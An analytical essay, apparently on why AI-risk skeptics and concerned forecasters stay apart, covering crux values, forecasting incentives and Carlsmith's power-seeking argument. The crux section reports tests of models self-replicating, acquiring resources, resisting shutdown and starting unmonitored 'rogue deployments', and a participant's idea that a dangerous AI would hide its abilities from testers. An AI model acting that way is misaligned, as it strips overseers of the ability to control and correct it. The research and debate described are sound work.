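This is how much a forecaster should expect to gain by moving from $p$ to $q$ if $q$ is right, when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. VOI averages this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

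Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of their results with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her current 25%.

The fall to 6.2% has a divergence of 0.0536, and the rise to 29.7% has a divergence of 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives a VOI of about 0.0127. More than four-fifths of that comes from the fall, which is the less likely answer.

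That number is hard to interpret without the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, the maximum is 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5% of it. For someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain of the answer, the maximum is only 0.0034. The organizers therefore reported VOI as a percentage of each person's maximum.

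The example describes a typical participant's best question. The organizers identified the most informative question for each person, and the median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. But the best question differed from person to person, and no single question resolving by 2030 had a median value above 2.5% in the concerned group or 1.2% among the skeptics.

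### Different cruxes for different people

The questions that would have been most informative to the concerned group were nearly useless to the skeptics, and the reverse was largely true. The first three events in this table were among the best cruxes for the concerned group, and the next three were the best for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does |
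|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Most people who have studied alignment accept a solution in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
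| An AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't fit together exactly as one person's forecasts would. With 11 people in each group, the order of most of the skeptics' questions is largely noise.)

The last event, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was on the organizers' list and appears to have happened in November 2026. The skeptics had thought such a proof twice as likely as the concerned group did, but hardly anyone planned to change their estimate of catastrophe much because of it. In 2023 the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't. The proof therefore did almost nothing to settle the dispute.

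Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, both of which come up often in public debate.

Better questions might exist. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 new questions about AI extinction risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. On average, they rated those resolving by 2030 nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively, still scored only 6.3% of the maximum, and it resolves in 2050.

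A deeper difficulty is that people may divide the subject into different parts. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of two questions about how governments would handle two crises. Someone who thinks both depend on general institutional competence would find the second question redundant, but someone who thinks each crisis requires different abilities would consider both essential. Giving everyone the same list of cruxes can hide this difference, so the essay proposes that each person also forecast the questions on the other's list.

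### The best shared crux

To find questions that would bring the camps together, the organizers used a related measure, the value of discrimination, or VOD. It starts with the disagreement between two people, which is the sum of what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. For probabilities $a$ and $b$, this simplifies to

$$J(a,b) = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a) = (a-b)\left(\log_{10}\frac{a}{1-a} - \log_{10}\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

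which is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds (here with logarithms to base 10). VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer is known:

$$\text{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[w\,J(a_C,b_C) + (1-w)\,J(a_{\text{not }C},b_{\text{not }C})\big]$$

The subscripts mark what each person would believe after each answer. To get the weight $w$, the organizers combined the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of those two people's odds. A positive VOD means the two people expect to disagree less after learning the answer.

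In the organizers' invented example, Alice puts the chance that AI will cause doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. They agree that the chance is 60% if AGI arrives, but she is almost sure it will and he is almost sure it won't. Learning whether AGI arrives would remove about 40% of their disagreement.

No real question came close to that. The best question was whether METR, or a project like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

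For a typical pair, the two forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.2% (the skeptic Blake) and 22.9% (the concerned participant Yael), a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise weight 22%. If METR reports the finding, Yael will rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (They seem to have applied the percentage from VOD to the gap in points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7.)

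The pair's views converge mainly if nothing is found, because Yael then becomes less worried. As with the question about alignment researchers, the expected change in the gap depends on whose probability you use. With Yael's 31.5%, the gap stays at 22.7 points on average.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

Evidence on the first part of this crux has arrived quickly. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI developer Anthropic on whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their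 past rate. They also think such a replicator would be hard to stop because it could not be switched off from any central point.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without people knowing, and had a motive to do so. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) addressed real incidents, including one that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

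This evidence is not enough to resolve the question as yes. The organizers required all three abilities, shown in real conditions or close simulations, and starting a rogue deployment is easier than surviving a determined effort to shut it down. But with four years left, the median skeptic's 1% looks too low, and the concerned group's 25% looks much more reasonable.

### Two kinds of yes

Even a clear announcement from METR might not persuade many people, because participants had different ideas of what a yes would look like. Several skeptics pictured an unimpressive result that met the question's wording. Blake thought evaluators might pressure a model into behavior they could then call dangerous, and gave a far lower chance that a model would do these things unprompted. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that the criteria had technically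 been met. James pointed out that the abilities might be weak, that the question did not require an AI to harm anyone, and that a yes would probably make people work harder on safeguards.

The two skeptics who would have raised their estimates most after a yes both thought it unlikely. Kim would have gone from 0.02% to 5% but gave the finding a 0.1% chance. Gus would have gone from 0.5% to 5% and gave it a 3.5% chance. Blake gave it a 15% chance but would barely have updated. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, since a coherent forecaster can't give a high chance to news that would multiply a tiny estimate many times over. The pattern also means that the skeptics who most expected a yes would have updated little on it.

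Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes answer would mean. Five would have raised their estimates by between 5 and 20 points, but Ume's would have fallen from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would hide them from its testers, so an AI that revealed them was probably on our side. Others would have been reassured that evaluators were doing their jobs well.

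People could easily disagree about the 2026 results in the same way. A skeptic can say that Zhou and Freeman's tests were simplified and that a company with an interest in AI safety ran them. A concerned reader can say that the tests show how close the danger is, or take comfort that researchers found it first. The organizers' rules allow for this disagreement, because evaluators would set their own standard for "effective", and researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, would decide which other projects counted.

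The moderators tried to find a version that skeptics would accept. They asked Blake about an AI that, given a harmless task such as making a dinner reservation, copied itself, gathered resources and resisted shutdown. Blake called this somewhat useful as a crux, but said that a limited incident might reduce the risk by raising the alarm. Real physical harm that continued or got worse would move Blake more.

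### AI systems as referees

If people can't agree on what the evidence means, perhaps an AI with a good forecasting record could judge it for them. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, the project that Harford described, regularly asks four leading AI models for the probability of various disasters and reports the median, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table compares its September 2026 forecasts of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity with those the institute's expert panel made in May and June.

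| Deadline | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford's figure of under 5% for 2050 may come from a different date, since the forecasts change. The models' estimates for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The case for listening to superforecasters rests on their record with ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched them on the institute's own benchmark, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions. The 2023 organizers had treated this possibility as a candidate crux. The median concerned participant gave a 33% chance that an AI would beat the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 19%.

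Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the answer, but *Not So Fast* also makes the more important point that the test questions are short-term. The tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk among humans, and there is no evidence yet that AI is different.

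A referee would need to make conditional forecasts and predict AI progress, and both abilities are in doubt. Conditional forecasts are needed to judge what a crux implies. When the institute tested AI models on them about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and experts whom Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. Human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

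Both sides would also have to accept the models as a referee. The models were very likely trained on text that includes earlier human estimates, so their 12.3% for 2100 is not independent of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, and a skeptic could dismiss it as a repetition of human estimates. Someone who fears that AI systems may deceive people would have an equally good reason to distrust a low number from the models.

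The institute is developing a way to test conditional forecasts using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position to see how often each outcome occurs. These tests could show whether AI reasons well about conditions in general, but they can't provide a track record on forecasting catastrophes. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that outcome will favor the experts' 0.3% forecast over the models' 0.47% by a likelihood ratio of about 1.002.

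## Time spent and rewards for changing one's mind

If no event will settle the dispute soon, people will have to persuade each other by argument. That takes hours of work and a reason to do it, and several participants in the 2022 tournament think too little of this work happened. If they are right, the forecasts stayed apart mainly because most people never engaged closely with the other side's case, and a longer or better-paid exchange might have brought the forecasts closer together.

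### What participants remember of 2022

One participant wrote that by the time the tournament merged its superforecaster and expert teams, everyone had been participating for months, and the organizers no longer required forum posts as they had when the teams first formed. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the same person added that other causes of the disagreement mattered more.

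Some teams had been quiet from the start. One participant thought only about a third of the team took part in the discussion. Another worked hard on the first round of forecasts, lost interest when nobody started a conversation, and asked to withdraw. Someone who stayed needed about 90 minutes for a single forecast on pandemics and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by the time teammates commented. Laird remembered many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but perhaps none in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls.

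Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who pointed a teammate to Pearl's work on causation, also blamed the software, because people had to click through many pages to find new comments. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he also wrote that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he could not explain to them why he disagreed. Few others were available to do it for him. An optional question about the computing power used in AI experiments drew forecasts from 33 superforecasters but only seven experts, two of whom specialized in AI.

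Some participants remembered the exchange more favorably. One thought the best discussions came in the later stages. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, sometimes by clearing up a misreading of the question, but conceded that this had little effect overall. A biology expert with nothing to contribute on AI went along with everyone else's predictions, so some of the changes in forecasts may not reflect persuasion.

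McCluskey concluded from the full report that AI experts and superforecasters converged somewhat on AI risk during the discussion stages, even though the superforecasters were becoming more skeptical. If so, the experts must have lowered their risk estimates more than the superforecasters. He suspected mild peer pressure, since superforecasters outnumbered experts on most questions.

Scott Alexander objected that participants had too little time to absorb the arguments about AI extinction. A reader of his blog replied that the case for AI risk contains no long proofs or difficult physics, and that participants had probably understood it and found it implausible. Learning the argument may well take only an evening, but judging its steps, such as whether training could give an AI dangerous goals, takes more knowledge of machine learning, and each side complained that the other lacked it. One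 participant on the skeptical side thought that most of the worried people in the tournament understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the serious criticisms. More study might therefore not have moved everyone in the same direction.

### Whether more hours brought more movement

Few minds changed even among the tournament's most active participants, which counts somewhat against the objection that people kept their views because they hardly engaged. But the most active people may have had the firmest opinions, and an active member of a silent team had nobody to learn from.

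Participants in the 2023 collaboration spent between 25 and 100 hours on a single dispute, whereas someone who put in the minimum time in 2022 would have spent at most about three hours per question. In 2023, participants could choose to work three to ten hours a week, and the organizers paid them by the hour up to that limit. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the maximum the organizers would pay for, and some people continued without pay. The median concerned participant worked 31 hours, a little under four a week.

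Yet the skeptics' median barely rose. The concerned group spent well under half as many hours, and its median moved further, even in log odds (0.29 against 0.18). Individual skeptics did revise their odds by larger factors, but in both directions, so the extra time may have made them reconsider without bringing them closer to the other side.

This evidence is only moderate, partly because the hours were not randomly assigned. A skeptic who volunteers for ten hours a week may be unusually curious or keen to win the argument, and those traits would have opposite effects on the forecast. Comparing people within each group would help a little, but with 11 people, a correlation between hours and movement would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

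Eight weeks may also be too short. Many of the tournament's experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk in the previous year alone, so 80 hours would not have given a skeptic half of one such year. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarize an opponent's arguments, and that it may take longer to reach. The 2023 skeptics had also been through the tournament already and had given forecasts below 1%, so the study left out anyone whom the earlier arguments had moved above that level. (This probably excluded few people, since the median superforecaster was at 0.38%.)

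Still, arguments seem to change minds mostly early on. An hour-long session at Harvard raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points on average. McCluskey saw the tournament's discussions fade early, and he gained almost nothing from reading other teams' summaries at the end, because those teams had rarely thought of anything important that his own had missed. If this is the usual pattern, another 80 hours would probably have changed little, and lack of time explains only a small part of the gap. Some people may need years to change their minds, but no exchange has lasted long enough to test this.

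### Why nobody can pay for a correct forecast of 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = 2(1-f)^2$$

where $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

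Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100, because the money would come 78 years after the forecast and there might be no one alive to collect it. Even if the answer were known tomorrow, a skeptic would gain little by updating. Suppose she is at 0.1% and the evidence justifies 3%. Moving to 3% improves her expected score by $2(0.03-0.001)^2$, or about 0.0017. If the organizers spread $10,000 evenly over the score's range from 0 to 2, she should expect to gain about $8 by changing her forecast. Someone who moves from 30% to 60%, when 60% is justified, should expect to gain $900.

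In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues recommended scoring by the logarithm of $f$ instead, because it is more sensitive to differences among small probabilities. Under that rule, the skeptic's move is worth more than a third as much as the move from 30% to 60%. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. Karger and colleagues rejected a proposal to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because they thought it would distort the forecasts and damage the credibility of tournaments.

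### Paying people to predict each other

For dates after 2030, the tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organizer divides forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the others to work carefully, the best way to match them is to work carefully too. They could also earn the prize by all making the same lazy guess, but in theory one forecaster who is known to do the work can prevent this, because the others can match that person only by doing the work themselves.

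Suppose the prize for predicting the experts' median is $100 minus $10 times the squared error in percentage points. A superforecaster thinks the probability of extinction from AI is 0.4%, and the experts' median turns out to be 3%. If she has listened to the experts and predicts 3%, she gets $100. If she assumes they agree with her, she is off by 2.6 points and gets $32.40.

This rule pays her to know what the experts think. In the 2021 version, though, the organizers score the forecaster's own estimate against the other group's median, and the theory assumes that she cares about both the truth and the prize. If $b$ is her belief, $m$ is the median she expects from the others, $\alpha$ is how much she cares about the truth and $\pi$ is the size of the prize, her best report is

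$$f = \frac{\alpha b + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}$$

The theory also assumes that everyone receives unbiased information about the same quantity, so she expects the others to reach the same belief she did. Then $m$ equals $b$, and she reports her belief. But when two groups know that they disagree, and $\alpha$ equals $\pi$, our superforecaster would report 1.7% even though nobody has persuaded her of anything. A larger prize would move her report closer to 3%.

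The main experiment behind the method took place in June 2021. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for a date less than four weeks away. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of prize.

| What the $100 prizes depended on | People | Median error (standardized, lower is better) | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
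| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy on this measure. It did slightly but significantly worse on a second measure, which used the full range of outcomes each person thought possible. Both kinds of scoring beat the random draw. The money was trivial, averaging about $1.20 per person, with five prizes for each group of more than 400 people. People evidently tried harder because they knew someone would check their answers.

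*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes this setup as much closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. Everyone in the experiment tried to match the forecasts of one panel of superforecasters, who had their own prizes for matching real outcomes. In the tournament, the two groups predicted each other's forecasts for 2100, and there was no outcome to check either group against. The experiment is good evidence for the method when the target group is trustworthy, but skeptics and concerned participants dispute each other's trustworthiness.

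In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). But the teams consisted of similar people, and their median forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 was well below the actual number, just under 379,000. Afterward, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, typically by about 15%.

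### What the payments rewarded

The tournament avoided paying people to misreport their own views by collecting those views separately from their predictions of other people's views. The drawback was that a participant's own forecast for 2100 did not affect their pay.

| Payment | What increased it | Financial effect of improving one's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores, for dates up to 2030 | Being close to the outcome | A gain |
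| Reciprocal scoring, for later dates | Predicting both groups' forecasts | None |
| Prizes for explanations | Persuading other people | None |
| Hourly pay in 2023 | Working longer, up to ten hours a week | None |

The designers wanted people to lose something by ignoring a good argument. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues measured an explanation by how much it reduced its readers' squared errors. If a reader goes from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the writer earns 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, the writer loses 0.16. They also wanted teams to be as wary of rejecting helpful explanations as of accepting misleading ones. This can work for a question that resolves in two years, because a team that ignores a good argument gets a worse score. For extinction by 2100, there is no outcome to put into the formula, and a participant who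 stayed at 0.1% or 25% lost no money for doing so.

Participants may not have understood the rules this way. McCluskey remembered the long-range scoring as comparing his forecast with the median of people he had not talked to. Someone who believed that would have had a reason to move toward the crowd's forecast and ignore evidence that was hard to put into words. McCluskey paid little attention to the rewards for influencing others, and thought the incentives were weak enough that either a love of accuracy or dogmatism could have outweighed them.

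Paying people to change their minds would be a poor remedy, since they would report changes they had not made. The organizers had no easy alternative, because scoring forecasts by how closely they match the other side's forecasts rewards conformity, and leaving them unscored gives people no financial reason to revise them.

Experts sometimes changed their forecasts a lot when accuracy was rewarded. For example, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million for one of the dates. However, few experts answered such questions, and most people are less attached to a view about training costs than to one about extinction. In a 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers take this as a sign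 that these people were less careful when nobody could soon prove them wrong. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2050 would give the same pattern of answers. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run. That mistake would have lowered their reciprocal scores, so it was probably sincere.

Weak rewards could explain why some people stopped reading and posting in 2022. They are a poor explanation for 2023, when some participants worked without pay and still changed their views little.

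### An experiment to separate time from rewards

A study could vary time and rewards independently. The organizers would recruit superforecasters who had taken part in neither project and randomly assign each one to 10 or 80 paid hours of exchange with concerned experts. They would separately assign each one at random to flat pay or pay that depended heavily on their forecasts. They would use the logarithmic rule to score forecasts of events within the next year on which the two camps disagree, so anyone who ignored a good argument from the other side could expect to lose money. Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 would stay unscored, so nobody could profit by copying someone else's.

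If lack of time is the obstacle, people given 80 hours should end with catastrophe forecasts closer to the experts' than people given ten hours, however they are paid. If the obstacle is rewards, people whose pay depends on their forecasts should change them more, even with only ten hours. The organizers would have to collect final forecasts from people who quit and count them in their original groups, because people who abandon an 80-hour commitment probably differ from those who finish it.

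About 60 people would be enough if each effect were as large and consistent as the concerned participants' average change in 2023, because every participant contributes to both comparisons. They would work about 2,700 hours in total, which is affordable for a project of this kind. Smaller effects would require several times as many people.

McCluskey suggested that the organizers promise to rescore everyone's forecasts in 2050 and publish the results. This reward would cost almost nothing, and it would give perhaps a dozen people a verified record of forecasting 28 years ahead. The prospect would probably mean more to a graduate student than to a retired superforecaster.

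## How arguments can be understood without persuading

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, each side could state the other's case fairly well, but their forecasts remained far apart. Some readers of the 2022 results had expected better understanding to close much of the gap, either because superforecasters would absorb the arguments for AI risk or because experts would spend more time with thoughtful skeptics.

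### What the test of understanding showed

In a survey after the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each side's case for its own view with its opponents' summary of that case.

| Whose argument | As that side put it | As the other side summarized it |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Many different things would have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction needs several things, many of them unprecedented, to go wrong |
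| Skeptics | Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The case for danger is mostly theoretical, with little evidence behind it |
| Concerned | Short-term incentives may make AI companies careless | Incentives may make AI developers less cautious |

Most of the other arguments matched about as well, but two important ones did not. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics' version left this out, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. The concerned group's version of the skeptics' case had no heading for the claim that 2100 is too soon, although one concerned participant called delays in adopting AI the skeptics' most helpful point. This omission is serious because timing accounts for much of the dispute.

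The test was also easy. The organizers sorted the answers under their own headings, knowing which side each answer came from. A stricter version would remove the names and ask skeptics to pick out the answers that fellow skeptics had written. If the skeptics did no better than chance, the concerned group would have shown that it could express skeptics' views as skeptics would. Many answers were also only a few words long, and someone can write "alignment is hard" without knowing why anyone thinks so.

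One forum exchange suggests how much a short summary can leave out. Eve, a skeptic, argued that real AI systems have limits built into their goals, such as making a lot of paper clips within a fixed time and budget, so they would have no reason to take over the world. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that worried researchers don't assume unlimited goals, and cited a paper showing that agents with limited goals can seek power too. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned this technique, and Wesley answered that its results covered it anyway. After three days and some bad temper, they found a question worth discussing, which was how much harm an AI's ordinary reasons for avoiding shutdown could lead to.

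Someone can summarize an argument perfectly without weighing it, just as a juror can accurately repeat the prosecutor's closing speech without asking how much it should count. The skeptics also listed an argument that the concerned group seldom gave, that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. A skeptic can accept this argument completely and keep a 0.1% estimate, because it justifies precautions without making the danger more likely.

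### Why a forecast might stay put

A forecaster may understand an argument but barely update because she expected to hear one like it. Suppose a skeptic thinks that advocates would produce a plausible case for AI catastrophe 95% of the time if the risk were high, and 90% of the time if it were low. Hearing such a case multiplies her odds of catastrophe by only 1.06, which raises her probability from 0.1% to about 0.106%. If the advocates failed to produce one, she should halve her odds. The 2023 skeptics had already spent months in a tournament where people argued about AI, so much of what they heard was probably familiar.

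This reasoning suits someone who knows the argument exists but can't check it. A skeptic who can examine the steps should ask whether they are right, and the answer might change her view a lot.

Forecasters can also discount a whole class of arguments. Gus, a skeptic, had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be wary of them all. Blake, another skeptic, said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Stella, on the concerned side, said one of the skeptics' best points was that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

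Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this distrust. One compared the debate to academic philosophy, which is full of arguments that have plausible premises but convince few philosophers other than the people who made them. Another thought the concerned side needs more steps in its argument only because it predicts a break with the past, while skeptics can point to history. A third asked whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they don't, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The institute has proposed studying that question and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse.

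Distrust of theory explains a forecast of 1% more easily than one of 0.1%. To stay near 0.1%, a skeptic has to be almost certain that the theoretical case is unsound, as with the comparison to displaced species. Skeptics gave examples of failed predictions but no count that would justify such certainty. Blake's example of the Y2K computer bug is weak because programmers spent years fixing it beforehand.

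A third possibility is that people have reasons they can't put into words. On a video call, Wesley tried to understand why Blake put the risk near one in a thousand. Blake accepted that AI might far surpass people, thought existing safeguards looked insufficient, and didn't know whether better ones would arrive in time, but admitted that this might seem inconsistent with the forecast. The moderator guessed that Blake was allowing for a million outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why 99% of those should be good for humans, since most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms would contain no humans.

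Blake may have been relying on experience. People who have forecast hundreds of events have seen many convincing stories fail for reasons nobody had listed, and they can't pass on that experience in an hour. But Wesley's question is a good one. On ordinary questions, an unforeseen complication usually leaves the world much as it was, but the two sides disagree about whether this will hold once machines are smarter than people.

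### When multiplying steps misleads

If six independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is 26%. Skeptics multiply probabilities this way for the steps that lead to extinction, while concerned participants do so for the steps needed for survival.

Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example of how this goes wrong. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who has survived four hard tests is probably stronger than he first looked,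 and Silver's later probabilities didn't allow for that. (The original 2% might still have been reasonable, as Arbital acknowledges.)

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If six steps each have an 80% chance but all depend on one underlying fact, such as how competent governments are, the chance that all six happen could be as high as 80%. Leaving out alternative routes also makes the answer too low, as does reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone who splits an event into 24 steps and gives each a 95% chance will put the event at 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each step 99.6%, which sounds overconfident.

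These objections apply equally to the concerned side's list. A civilization that solves one safety problem is more likely to solve the next, and there may be several ways to survive. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which people add up many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimate each. If ten routes can't occur together and each has a true chance of 2%, the total is 20%. Someone who won't assign any of them less than 5% will get at least 50%.

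### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting an argument into steps can still show where people disagree. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then funded a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review the argument.

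For the review, the firm Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, work alone in September 2022 and give a probability for each premise and for the conclusion. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. Everyone could update their probabilities one last time in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median working alone, 2022 | Final median, 2023 |
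|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in very harmful ways, causing perhaps $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
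| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters ended up more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises. Their final medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So the two sides agreed about the technology but still disagreed about the conclusion. Most of the dispute was over whether dangerous systems would do great harm and whether people would then permanently lose control.

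The superforecasters' median for the conclusion rose from 0.3% to 1%, but discussion may not have caused the rise. By then, other people had joined and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Estimates built from long chains of premises can also be unreliable. One AI expert gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.007%, but put the overall risk at 5%. Another's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. These two may have been considering routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or they may have forgotten to assume that the earlier premises were true when judging each later one. Most of the other experts gave an overall estimate close to the product of their probabilities.

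The superforecasters also answered a shorter version of the question. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4%, while their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. The extra 130 years and the smaller number of steps could each account for some of the difference.

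Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. The reviews' arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so he had partly expected the superforecasters to disagree.

Experts on the argument disagreed even more widely. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects responses from researchers and philosophers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, and David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave nearly the same probability for the first premise (77% and 75%) and the same probability for the last (98%), but Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65% and Thorstad at 0.00002%. They differed most on the third premise, which Kokotajlo put at 75% and Thorstad at 0.1%.

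Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to only 44%, and he was one of several reviewers who worried that dividing the argument into stages makes the risk look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland made the related complaint that the premises lead people to ask whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when they should ask whether it reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland's question would probably raise many people's estimates, for the same reason that starting from the list of things needed for survival does.

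### Demonstrations instead of theory

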